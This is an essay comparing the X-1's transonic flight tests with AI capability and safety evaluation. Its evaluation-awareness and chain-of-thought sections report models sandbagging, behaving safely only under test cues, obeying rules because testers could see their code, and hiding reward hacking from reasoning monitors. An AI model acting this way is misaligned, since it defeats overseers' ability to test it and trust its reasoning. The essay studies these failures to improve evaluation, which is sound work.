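Contamination usually makes ability look too high. Suppose a new model would answer 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly if it had seen none of them, but it saw a fifth of them in training and gets all of those right. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. If its predecessor had seen none of the questions and scored 50%, the measured step between the two models will be 18 points, although the true step is 10.

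A series of false alarms about a dangerous ability could lead developers to take the next high score less seriously, even though each one may err on the safe side by prompting them to strengthen safeguards too early. Contamination is more worrying in a test of behaviour, because a model that has read about the test scenario may recognise it and give the expected answer. Anthropic's report discusses contaminated evaluation data as something that could distort its evidence that the company's models had no consistent dangerous goals.

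Keeping questions secret is the simplest protection against memorisation. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, published 112 and kept the other 432 private. Rewording questions is another check, because a model that has memorised an answer should do noticeably worse on a variant. Among the 12 best models, reliability on the originals and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, so there was little sign of memorisation.

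Models did rely on familiar answers in another way. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what the question had changed. A benchmark containing the original puzzle would have credited the model with reasoning it had not done.

### Models that recognise a test

Better prompts and tools can often fix weak elicitation, but they may not help when the model reacts to being tested. A model might behave more safely than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly at a task, which researchers call sandbagging. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

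IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models received harmful and harmless requests in different styles. The models learned to respond safely in the style that marked a test and unsafely in realistic settings. Across this and three similar experiments, models found more shortcuts as they became more capable, even while their real abilities improved. The researchers built these loopholes deliberately, so the experiments show that ordinary training methods can produce such behaviour, but not how common it is in released models.

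A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the problem when its behaviour does not. In one example published by OpenAI, a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It wrote that there was no penalty for doing so and that perhaps nobody could know. It then noted that the testers could see any code it ran, and decided to follow the instruction. A tester who looked only at the result would have recorded correct behaviour. But the model had followed the instruction because someone might be watching, so the result is weak evidence about what it would do unwatched.

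Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, offers a broader explanation in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He thinks reinforcement learning gives models something like a general idea of a grader, which influences their behaviour even outside training. He cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If he is right, the problem goes beyond models behaving well in tests and badly elsewhere, because a model could also damage real systems while acting as though someone were scoring the attempt.

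Developers can check for evaluation awareness by giving a model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work. A large difference in behaviour would be strong evidence of a problem. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. More capable models will probably be better at spotting disguised tests, so this check may become less reliable just as developers need it more, as the X-1's gauge did near Mach 1.

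### Training that spoils the evidence

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for cheating because it can reveal what behaviour hides. This works only if training does not teach the model to leave the evidence out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example of this. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

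*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on a training run in which a penalty could reach the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

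As a rough calculation, suppose a sample had 1,000 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, as the suspicious features did. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have found 888 hacks at the start and about 801 at the end, so its count would have fallen by 10% while the true number rose by 26%. The X-1's gauge was inaccurate, but its readings between 8 and 10 October did show that the speed had increased.

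Google's run was small and did not contribute to any production model, but similar accidents have affected important models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made this kind of mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). This was at least the company's second separate incident. The 8% measures how often the mistake occurred, not how much it changed the model's reasoning, which would be harder to establish.

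The obvious remedy is to leave the reasoning out of the scoring. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says his team rewarded only what the model did during reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that an earlier stage of training still put some pressure on the reasoning.

A model's reasoning may reveal less about its cheating even when only its final output is scored. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports an experiment in which a model could solve a problem by reading the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. The researchers penalised the words "ground truth" only in the final output. The words almost disappeared from the model's reasoning too, but it kept reading the answer from the variable. When the researchers used a language model to judge the output instead of penalising the phrase, the reasoning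 again mentioned the cheating less.

Developers may also discover late that written reasoning was a poor guide from the start. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. A reassuring record of the model's reasoning was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, although this does not show that the model hid anything.

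### Checking the result from outside

The NACA could correct Yeager's speed because there was a true value to find. The air at a given height has a certain pressure whether or not an aircraft is there. Engineers can track an aircraft's height by radar, measure the pressure at that height separately, and compare it with the pressure measured at the boom. Below the speed of sound, the same formula then gives any aircraft's Mach number from the total and static pressures.

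Some AI abilities also allow an outside check. A tester can check a model's report that it broke into a test computer by seeing whether it gained access. If it did, the model has the ability. A failure proves much less, because better elicitation might have succeeded, and testers have no agreed quantity from which to calculate how much ability the test missed. When the test is for a tendency to cheat or deceive, the behaviour may be hard to recognise even when it occurs.

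Testers can still change one part of a test to see whether it is causing the error, as McLaughlin's team did by replacing the tube. Kelly and colleagues had two AI models classify the causes of wrong answers, and the models agreed 84% of the time, which suggests the classifications did not depend heavily on which model made them. This is weaker evidence than McLaughlin had, because two language models may make the same mistakes, whereas the NACA had tested its new tube away from the X-1.

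The X-1 disturbed the air it was measuring, but in nearly the same way whenever it flew at the same speed and angle, so a correction worked out in 1948 could help engineers interpret a flight from 1947. An AI model, however, can change in response to the measurement itself, either during a test or through later training. The NACA could publish its airspeed corrections without making them less accurate, but if a developer publishes the details of a disguised test, those details may end up in the next model's training data and help that model detect the test.

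## What a safe result at one level says about the next

A test result, however accurate, applies only to the level tested. When Yeager landed after reaching Mach 0.92, the engineers knew the X-1 could survive that speed. To expect it to survive Mach 0.945 as well, they needed some reason to think that any serious trouble there would have shown signs at 0.92. AI developers reason the same way when they use tests of one model to decide whether to build a stronger one.

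### The distance between warning and harm

Stepwise testing assumes that trouble produces a noticeable sign at a level that is still safe, and that the next step is smaller than the distance between that sign and the harm. Suppose a vibration starts at Mach 0.90 and would break the aircraft at 0.95. A team that flies 0.03 faster each time will make at least one flight between those speeds. A team that flies 0.10 faster each time may pass both speeds in a single step. The gap is half the size of that step, so if the team does not know where the vibration starts, it has only about a one in two chance of getting the warning first.

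The team has to choose its step before it knows the size of the gap. It can estimate the gap from ground tests or from trends in earlier flights, but for the X-1 both became unreliable near Mach 1.

### What engineers could predict from models

Bell's flights gave almost no sign of transonic trouble. At the mid-1947 conference, according to Young, Soulé reported no significant effects from shock waves at the highest speed flown by then, about Mach 0.82. His warning about speeds above Mach 0.85 came mainly from laboratory tests. Engineers had learned very little from more than 20 safe flights about a speed only slightly higher.

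Even the laboratory predictions extended only to about Mach 0.93. Aerodynamicists expected the nose to pitch either up or down at the speed of sound, but they did not know which, so the pilot could not plan the right correction.

Model tests could also be wrong about speeds within the range they covered. In tests of falling models with wings like the X-1's, the wing's drag peaked at Mach 0.97 to 0.98. On the aircraft, NACA engineers found the peak at Mach 0.92, measured halfway along the wing. The models had simple cylindrical bodies that disturbed the air very little, whereas the X-1's fuselage sped up the air over the wing. The X-1's wing therefore reached its peak drag at a speed about Mach 0.05 lower than the model tests had indicated, an error as large as Yeager's whole speed increase on 10 October.

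### Trends that reversed or gave no warning

Flight results were more realistic, but extrapolating from them in a straight line could predict a change in the wrong direction. The X-1's trim reversed at about Mach 0.90 and again at 0.94. An engineer who extrapolated the trend at Mach 0.89 would have prepared for the nose to drop more strongly, and one who did so at 0.92 would have prepared for it to rise more strongly, but both would have been wrong within a step or two.

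The changes came even closer together near Mach 1. On the NACA's X-1, the nose tended to drop at speeds up to Mach 0.99, rise between Mach 0.99 and 1.0, and drop again above that. The upward tendency spanned only Mach 0.01, a third of the increment in Williams's cautious 1946 plan, so even that plan could have skipped it. The pattern also depended on altitude. On the Air Force's aircraft, the nose rose distinctly at about Mach 0.9 at low altitude, but the same change was barely noticeable higher up.

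The rudder, which turns the nose left or right, was a worse case because its trend was flat up to Mach 0.9. The NACA measured how much rudder the pilot needed to point the nose one degree away from the direction of flight. The figure stayed at about 1.5 from Mach 0.35 to 0.9, then reached about 16.5 at Mach 0.99. A team watching this measurement up to Mach 0.9 would have had no reason to expect the rudder to lose about nine-tenths of its effect. The decline may have been gradual, since the NACA had no measurements between Mach 0.9 and 0.99, and the NACA doubted the accuracy of its instrument at 0.99.

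The elevator began to lose effectiveness well before Mach 0.87, so engineers had a long warning that it would fail. The rudder failed at about the same speed with much less warning, but the X-1 stayed steady without it. The more dangerous failure happened to have the longer warning, which the team had not planned. Later pilots were less fortunate when the X-1A and X-2 went out of control at much higher speeds.

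Some warning signs turned out not to mark real limits, and a team that stopped at every worrying trend would have stayed below the speed of sound. Early in the NACA's flights, the side-to-side oscillation looked as if it might limit the aircraft to about Mach 0.95, because it made the liquid-oxygen tank lose pressure and could stop the engine. After engineers screwed down the spoilers, small panels on the wing, the oscillation occurred less often and the aircraft went faster. Theorists had made a more famous error of this kind when their calculations seemed to show that drag would become infinite at Mach 1.

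### Previewing a higher speed in a hard turn

Yeager flew turns at about 3 g to try to get the warning earlier, in a manoeuvre he could end by easing off the controls.

On 8 September, a 2.5 g manoeuvre produced the heavy buffeting and nose-up tendency that Yeager then experienced on the next two flights, so the method seemed to work. But the gauge's usual error suggests that his true speed on 8 September was already about Mach 0.92. If so, the manoeuvre had not previewed the effects of a higher speed.

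A hard turn only partly reproduces the physical conditions of faster flight. In Yeager's P-84 comparison, the wing had to produce three times as much lift in the turn at Mach 0.76 as in straight flight at Mach 0.82. Dynamic pressure, the pressure due to the aircraft's motion, grows with the square of speed and was about 14% lower in the turn. Relative to wing area and dynamic pressure, the lift was therefore about 3.5 times as great as in straight flight. This required the wing to meet the air at a steeper angle, so similar shaking came from a different pattern of flow.

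The difference between the two speeds also depends on the wing. The NACA later found that its thicker-winged X-1 started buffeting at a lower Mach number than the Air Force's at the same lift coefficient. The gap between the aircraft seemed to narrow at higher speeds, so even a correction worked out for the X-1 itself at Mach 0.85 could be wrong at 0.95.

Previewing higher speeds also required a working elevator. When Yeager found on 8 October that he could no longer stall the aircraft, he had lost much of his ability to do this just before he needed it most.

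### Flutter and the choice of what to measure

Flight testers have studied this problem most thoroughly in flutter, a vibration of the wing or tail that grows by drawing energy from the passing air and can destroy an aircraft within seconds. At lower speeds, a disturbed wing shakes briefly and settles. Engineers call the rate at which the shaking dies away damping, and flutter begins when damping falls to zero.

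In the 1930s, German engineers flew aircraft at gradually higher speeds while shaking them at their natural frequencies. They plotted the size of the vibrations against speed to estimate the speed at which the vibrations would grow without limit. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938.

Later testers often disturbed the aircraft briefly and measured how quickly the shaking stopped. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which they predicted flutter by extrapolating damping from lower speeds, and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible. A third case is more troubling for stepwise testing, because flutter began at a lower speed than the aircraft had already flown. Perhaps nothing had disturbed the aircraft enough on the earlier, faster flight to start flutter, so a safe flight may not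 even show that the same speed will be safe next time. After this case, the testers routinely pulsed the controls and fired small explosive charges as they raised the speed.

Damping at one speed can be a poor guide to damping at the next because flutter usually involves two vibrations, such as a wing's bending and twisting. They have different frequencies at low speed, but air forces bring the frequencies together as speed rises. When the frequencies nearly match, the two vibrations combine and can draw energy from the air. Damping may hardly change while the frequencies are apart, then drop sharply as they converge.

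In 1964 Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger proposed a flutter margin that uses the frequencies as well as the damping. Suppose the two vibrations die away at rates *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and have angular frequencies *ω*₁ and *ω*₂. Let *n*₁ = *σ*₁² + *ω*₁² and *n*₂ = *σ*₂² + *ω*₂². The margin can then be written as:

*F* = *σ*₁*σ*₂ { [(*n*₂ − *n*₁)/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂)]² + 4(*σ*₁*n*₂ + *σ*₂*n*₁)/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂) }

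*F* is positive while both vibrations die away and reaches zero when one of them no longer does. The formula includes the difference between the two frequencies, so *F* starts to fall as they approach each other, even if neither damping rate has changed.

The table shows this for a simplified wing. Its two vibrations start with natural frequencies of 8 and 12 radians per second, and both die away at a rate of 0.5 per second. The link between them grows in proportion to dynamic pressure.

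| Dynamic pressure, as a share of the level that causes flutter | Damping of the weaker vibration, as a share of its starting value | Flutter margin, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% | 51% |
| 90% | 100% | 19% |
| 95% | 100% | 10% |
| 98% | 41% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Engineers who tracked only damping would see no change up to 95% of the flutter pressure, so a 10% step could easily take them from no warning to flutter. Those who tracked the margin would see it fall from the start. A straight line through its values at 50% and 70% would predict flutter at about 112%, which is dangerously high, but a line through 70% and 90% would predict it at about 102%. In this example the margin falls with the square of the pressure, so engineers who knew that could fit the right curve and predict flutter exactly.

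The margin is harder to use on real aircraft, because engineers need accurate frequencies and damping for both vibrations, and because it covers only flutter that involves two of them. In one wind-tunnel experiment, the margin predicted flutter at 39 metres per second, and flutter began at 40.5. When an aircraft has many vibrations, engineers may not know which two will combine. In a comparison of ten possible pairs, only one gave accurate predictions at every test speed. Predictions from low-speed tests were often poor and improved as the aircraft approached flutter, so they were least accurate when engineers had the most room to act.

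*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared the flutter margin with several alternatives, using flight data from an experimental wing. Another approach, described in Tech Briefs, corrects a theoretical model of the aircraft with measurements made during the flight. If the model includes the right physics, it can predict a collapse in damping before any decline appears in the measurements.

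### Abrupt abilities in language models

AI researchers have similarly argued about whether dangerous abilities could appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

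Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused much of this abruptness. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. When the researchers counted the wrong digits instead, they found that the models improved gradually. More than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests were measured with two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

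The same effect occurs in tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* to the power *n*. The table shows six hypothetical models, each with half the error rate per step of the one before.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
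| 1 | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 98% | 78% |

Between the second and fifth models, accuracy per step rises by only 3.5 percentage points, but success on the long task rises from under 2% to 61%. If a developer gave the second model 20 long tasks, it would have a 71% chance of failing all of them. The developer might then conclude that the ability was many models away, when the next model would succeed about one time in eight.

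Schaeffer and colleagues therefore gave developers a good reason to measure performance on individual steps, but much less reason to feel reassured. Someone who needs a model to complete all 100 steps is not helped by one that completes 99. The jump in what that person can do is real, even though the developer could have predicted it from a smoother measure. Like the flutter margin, accuracy per step is useful because it changes while the outcome that matters still looks the same.

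The calculation is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the third model's accuracy were 98% but the developer measured it as 98.5%, the predicted success rate on the long task would be 22% instead of 13%. Real models can also do better on long tasks than the formula predicts, because they notice and correct mistakes, or worse, because their accuracy falls as the task continues. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that accuracy fell after models' own earlier errors had entered the record of the task. Making the models larger did not solve this, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. A change in training can therefore improve long-task performance more quickly than a developer would expect from size alone.

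### Predicting the next model

In 2023 OpenAI reported some success in predicting GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. It forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. But it also reported that on a test of judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, while GPT-4 did far better than any of them. As with the X-1's trim, extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

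Such predictions have a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern. A developer can choose tasks with steadier trends, so the 39% is not the chance that a careful forecast will succeed, but it shows why a good fit on one task is weak evidence about another.

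A trend in Anthropic's 2026 results changed direction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives scores on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. A straight line through the first two scores predicts about 46% for the third, almost 17 points too low. The early fall may have been noise, and the three models may differ too much to form a single trend, but either would also be a reason not to extrapolate from a few models.

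A flat score can mean that the test no longer detects gains in capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also gives one limitation of its argument about misaligned models as the possibility that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

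Experts can also disagree about whether a warning has already appeared. In August, Anthropic judged that the risk from its models' ability to automate AI research was low. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this was right for the models of 15 July, but those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early threshold is useful only if people recognise that it has been crossed before the harm is close.

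The next model may also arrive soon after the last assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, placed the model well below the company's human researchers. By 23 September, about three weeks later, METR (2026) had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on a task about speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. It still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to reach the most serious level, the ability to automate AI research fully.

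### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can also miss a danger because it is rare. A test may include a few thousand requests, while a popular model receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of requests to predict what would happen in a much larger one.

Jones and colleagues began by replacing a yes-or-no result with the probability that a model complies with a request, which they call the request's elicitation probability. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries the request once will probably see a refusal and miss this small risk. Measuring the probability lets the tester compare the risk with others.

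Jones and colleagues then looked at the riskiest requests in the sample. For a probability *p*, they calculated a score of −log(−log *p*). In many cases, the highest score rose by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 10^−6 to 10^−4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

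The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and on questions that offered models a chance to seek power or avoid shutdown. They compared it with a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests. The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

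| Forecast | Average error of their method | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest dangerous request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of dangerous requests above a chosen risk level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, predicted from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead a model to choose a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.10 |

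The method was clearly better than the alternative, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the riskiest request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer could therefore get a useful estimate in most cases and a badly wrong one in the rest, with no obvious way to tell which is which beforehand.

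Larger samples made the forecasts more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error at a gate, and their method underestimated the riskiest request in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller but more realistic test, which sampled full answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

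These forecasts covered sets of requests at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, and the models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The sample and the larger sets also came from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, so the riskiest request after release may be of a kind missing from the sample.

The method also predicts how the same model will behave with more use, not how a stronger model will behave. For the X-1, this would be more like forecasting the hundredth flight at Mach 0.9 than the first at Mach 1. Developers could still try comparing models by their elicitation probabilities. If one model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts and the next succeeds once in 50, a single attempt would probably fail with both, but the twentyfold increase would be a clear warning. This would be roughly similar to Yeager's hard turns, because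 the developer would make an existing model show a weak form of what a later one might do regularly.

### Would current biology tests catch a sudden change?

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns the ability to replace rare weapons experts. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubts that the same tests would reveal a sudden change in advance.

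In the tests, experts used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult research in two tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was or relied on research that was only loosely relevant.

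The estimated time saved grew by almost 80%, while feasibility remained low. Feasibility could stay low through several models and then rise quickly if a workable plan requires many judgements to all be right. With ten judgements, a model that gets each right 70% of the time would produce a sound plan only about 3% of the time, compared with about 35% for a model that gets each right 90% of the time. Time saved could rise steadily throughout, so neither score alone would show how close a model was to a rapid rise in feasibility.

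Mowshowitz also asks what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Without an answer, a rise from 8.4 to 15 days shows that the model has improved but not how far it is from the threshold. He worries more that someone will find a way around the models' current weaknesses. That could happen after release, once many more people have spent months working with a model that Anthropic's testers used for a limited time.

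The best reply is that Anthropic adds safeguards without waiting for a perfect forecast. In September, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold, and it kept its existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November release follows the same pattern. Everyone can use Fable 5.2 with strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. If the tests missed a sudden improvement, the existing safeguards would still apply to most users.

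This is a good answer for dangers the safeguards already cover, but it is weaker for new kinds of weapons, because Anthropic's policy calls for extending its protections to more uses once a model reaches the higher threshold. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 might not recognise the first requests that showed a model could now help with something new. Vetted users of Mythos 5.2 would face fewer restrictions, so Anthropic would depend more on having chosen them well.

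## Safety margins and the ability to turn back

A team that cannot reliably predict the results of its next step will sometimes run into unexpected trouble. Small steps limit how far it goes into that trouble, but they do not get it out. Yeager survived losing elevator control because the X-1 held together at a speed for which nobody could calculate the loads, and because he could slow down and land. With a weaker aircraft or a worse place to land, the same steps would have led to the same failure, and he might not have survived it.

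### Strength and altitude

In a memo he drafted in March 1944, Kotcher proposed making the aircraft extra strong for safety, since it would not need to carry much. The Army and the NACA later set the requirement at 18 g, so the structure had to carry 18 times the aircraft's weight without breaking. Young puts this at about 50% more than for any existing fighter, so the strongest fighters were presumably built for about 12 g. Benson Hamlin, one of Bell's designers, argued against the requirement and lost, and later called it just an "ignorance factor". That was a fair description, because nobody knew enough about the loads near Mach 1 to calculate a figure.

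The extra strength was hard to provide because the NACA also wanted unusually thin wings. Bell managed it with aluminium skins half an inch thick where the wings met the fuselage. Goodlin's pull-ups of just over 8 g used less than half of this strength, and Yeager does not seem to have come near 18 g on any flight up to Mach 1. Hamlin may therefore have been right that the figure was too high, but nobody could have shown that before the flights.

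Flying high provided a second margin. The force of the air on a wing or tail depends on dynamic pressure, *q*, which equals ½*ρV*², where *ρ* is the air's density and *V* is the aircraft's speed. The square of the speed of sound is 1.4*p*/*ρ*, where *p* is the pressure of the surrounding air. Engineers can therefore also write dynamic pressure in terms of the Mach number, *M*:

*q* = 0.7*pM*²

At a given Mach number, dynamic pressure falls in proportion to air pressure. Soulé told the mid-1947 conference that the X-1 had experienced a dynamic pressure of about 250 pounds per square foot at Mach 0.8 and 30,000 feet, and would experience about 65 at the same Mach number and 60,000 feet. He doubted that a loss of control at 60,000 feet could break the aircraft. Calculating from standard air pressures gives about 280 and 67, so his figure for 30,000 feet may have come from a slightly higher flight.

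The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Flight | Mach number | Altitude in feet | Dynamic pressure in pounds per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-1 at the speed in Bell's contract | 0.80 | 30,000 | 280 |
| Yeager, 10 October 1947 | 0.997 | 37,000 | 315 |
| Yeager, 14 October 1947 | 1.06 | 43,000 | 270 |
| De Havilland's fatal flight, 1946 | 0.875 | 7,500 | 860 |

Yeager flew about a third faster on 14 October than Bell's contract had required, but at about the same dynamic pressure. His step past Mach 1 did not increase that pressure either. (Young also gives 40,000 feet for the flight of 10 October, which would make its dynamic pressure about 270 pounds per square foot.) At 30,000 feet, Mach 1.06 would have meant almost 500 pounds per square foot. The Army's engineers had wanted to fly as high as practical to keep the pressure low, because they feared pitching or buffeting that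 the pilot could not easily control.

De Havilland flew at more than three times Yeager's dynamic pressure, at a lower Mach number. More altitude might not have saved him, because the violent pitching oscillation that broke up his aircraft could have started higher up too. But the thinner air would have put less load on the structure with each swing.

Altitude also had dangers. The NACA worried about high-speed stalls and about what would happen to the pilot if the cockpit lost pressure at 50,000 or 60,000 feet. Yeager usually flew at around 40,000 feet, which gave him only part of the margin Soulé had described.

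### How Yeager turned back

The X-1 stayed steady when its elevator became ineffective on 10 October, so Yeager had time to shut down the engine and slow to speeds he had already explored, where the elevator worked. The rest of the flight was mostly routine because the X-1 always landed without power, which he had practised on three glides and all seven of his earlier powered flights.

But on the way down, the windscreen iced over and Yeager could not clear it. He flew on instruments while Frost, alongside in a jet, talked him down to Rogers Dry Lake, a natural landing field of 44 square miles. A year earlier, Goodlin's brakes had failed on his first landing at Muroc, the air base beside the lake, and the X-1 had rolled nearly 8,000 feet, off the end of the runway and onto the lake bed. Bell had made the X-1's earliest glides at an ordinary airfield in Florida, where Bell's pilot Jack Woolams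 landed 400 feet short of the runway on the first attempt.

Yeager could get out of the X-1 safely only by landing it. Frost, who had been seriously injured bailing out of a burning fighter in 1945, told him that he could not survive a bailout from the X-1. The parachute Yeager wore served mainly as a seat cushion. The aircraft had no duplicate systems, and a single supply of nitrogen forced propellant into the engine, worked the landing gear and pressurised the cockpit.

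Slowing down might not have been safe either. Soulé had warned that conditions could change critically between speeding up and slowing down, and that a long glide into denser air could be extremely dangerous. When the elevator became effective again, it caused a jolt of about 0.7 g in the case the NACA recorded. The structure was built for 18 g, so its margin of strength also made it safer to turn back.

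The equipment for turning back could fail too. On 2 December 1946, Bell partly filled the tanks with water and alcohol so that Goodlin could test the valves for releasing propellant in flight. As the B-29 carried him up, a nitrogen valve failed and he could not empty the liquid-oxygen tank. The X-1's landing gear could not safely support the extra weight. Bell could either drop the X-1 and lose it, or land the bomber with the X-1 less than a foot above the runway and its nosewheel unable to lock in the retracted position. Goodlin retracted the wheel just before touchdown, and the bomber landed safely.

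Bell discovered this weakness with a harmless liquid in the tank. By the time of Yeager's powered flights, the countdown included a check of the jettison system, which Frost watched from his jet. Even returning without a launch could be dangerous, as the 1951 explosion of the third X-1 showed.

### Margins in AI development

An AI developer can create a margin by setting the warning level in its tests below the level it considers dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two levels, larger than the fourfold interval between its tests. Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level in one test. By the next test, its effective compute will have grown at most fourfold, so it will still need to grow by at least another 50% to reach the dangerous level. In the worst case, the developer then has about 2.2 months to prepare safeguards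 if effective compute grows ninefold a year, or about 1.1 months if it grows 81-fold.

Like the 18 g requirement, the factor of six was a judgement made without good data. A developer can also use up this margin more easily without noticing. If weak elicitation hides as much ability as a 50% increase in effective compute would add, the developer may have no time left to respond when the warning comes. A sudden gain in one ability could have the same effect.

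Developers can also adopt safeguards before they know whether a model needs them. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that the threshold required. These included software that blocked dangerous answers and limits on how quickly data could leave the company's systems, which made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic could relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

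OpenAI did something similar with Astra, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It concluded on 7 August that the model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, and began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools. It also applied its strictest security to the model more than three weeks before confirming that Astra had crossed the threshold.

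But OpenAI was still building some of this protection when it needed it, so many training and testing jobs involving Astra had to wait until the company could move them to more secure systems. Bell, by contrast, had built the X-1's extra strength into the aircraft before its first flight. Safety margins for AI also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it covers.

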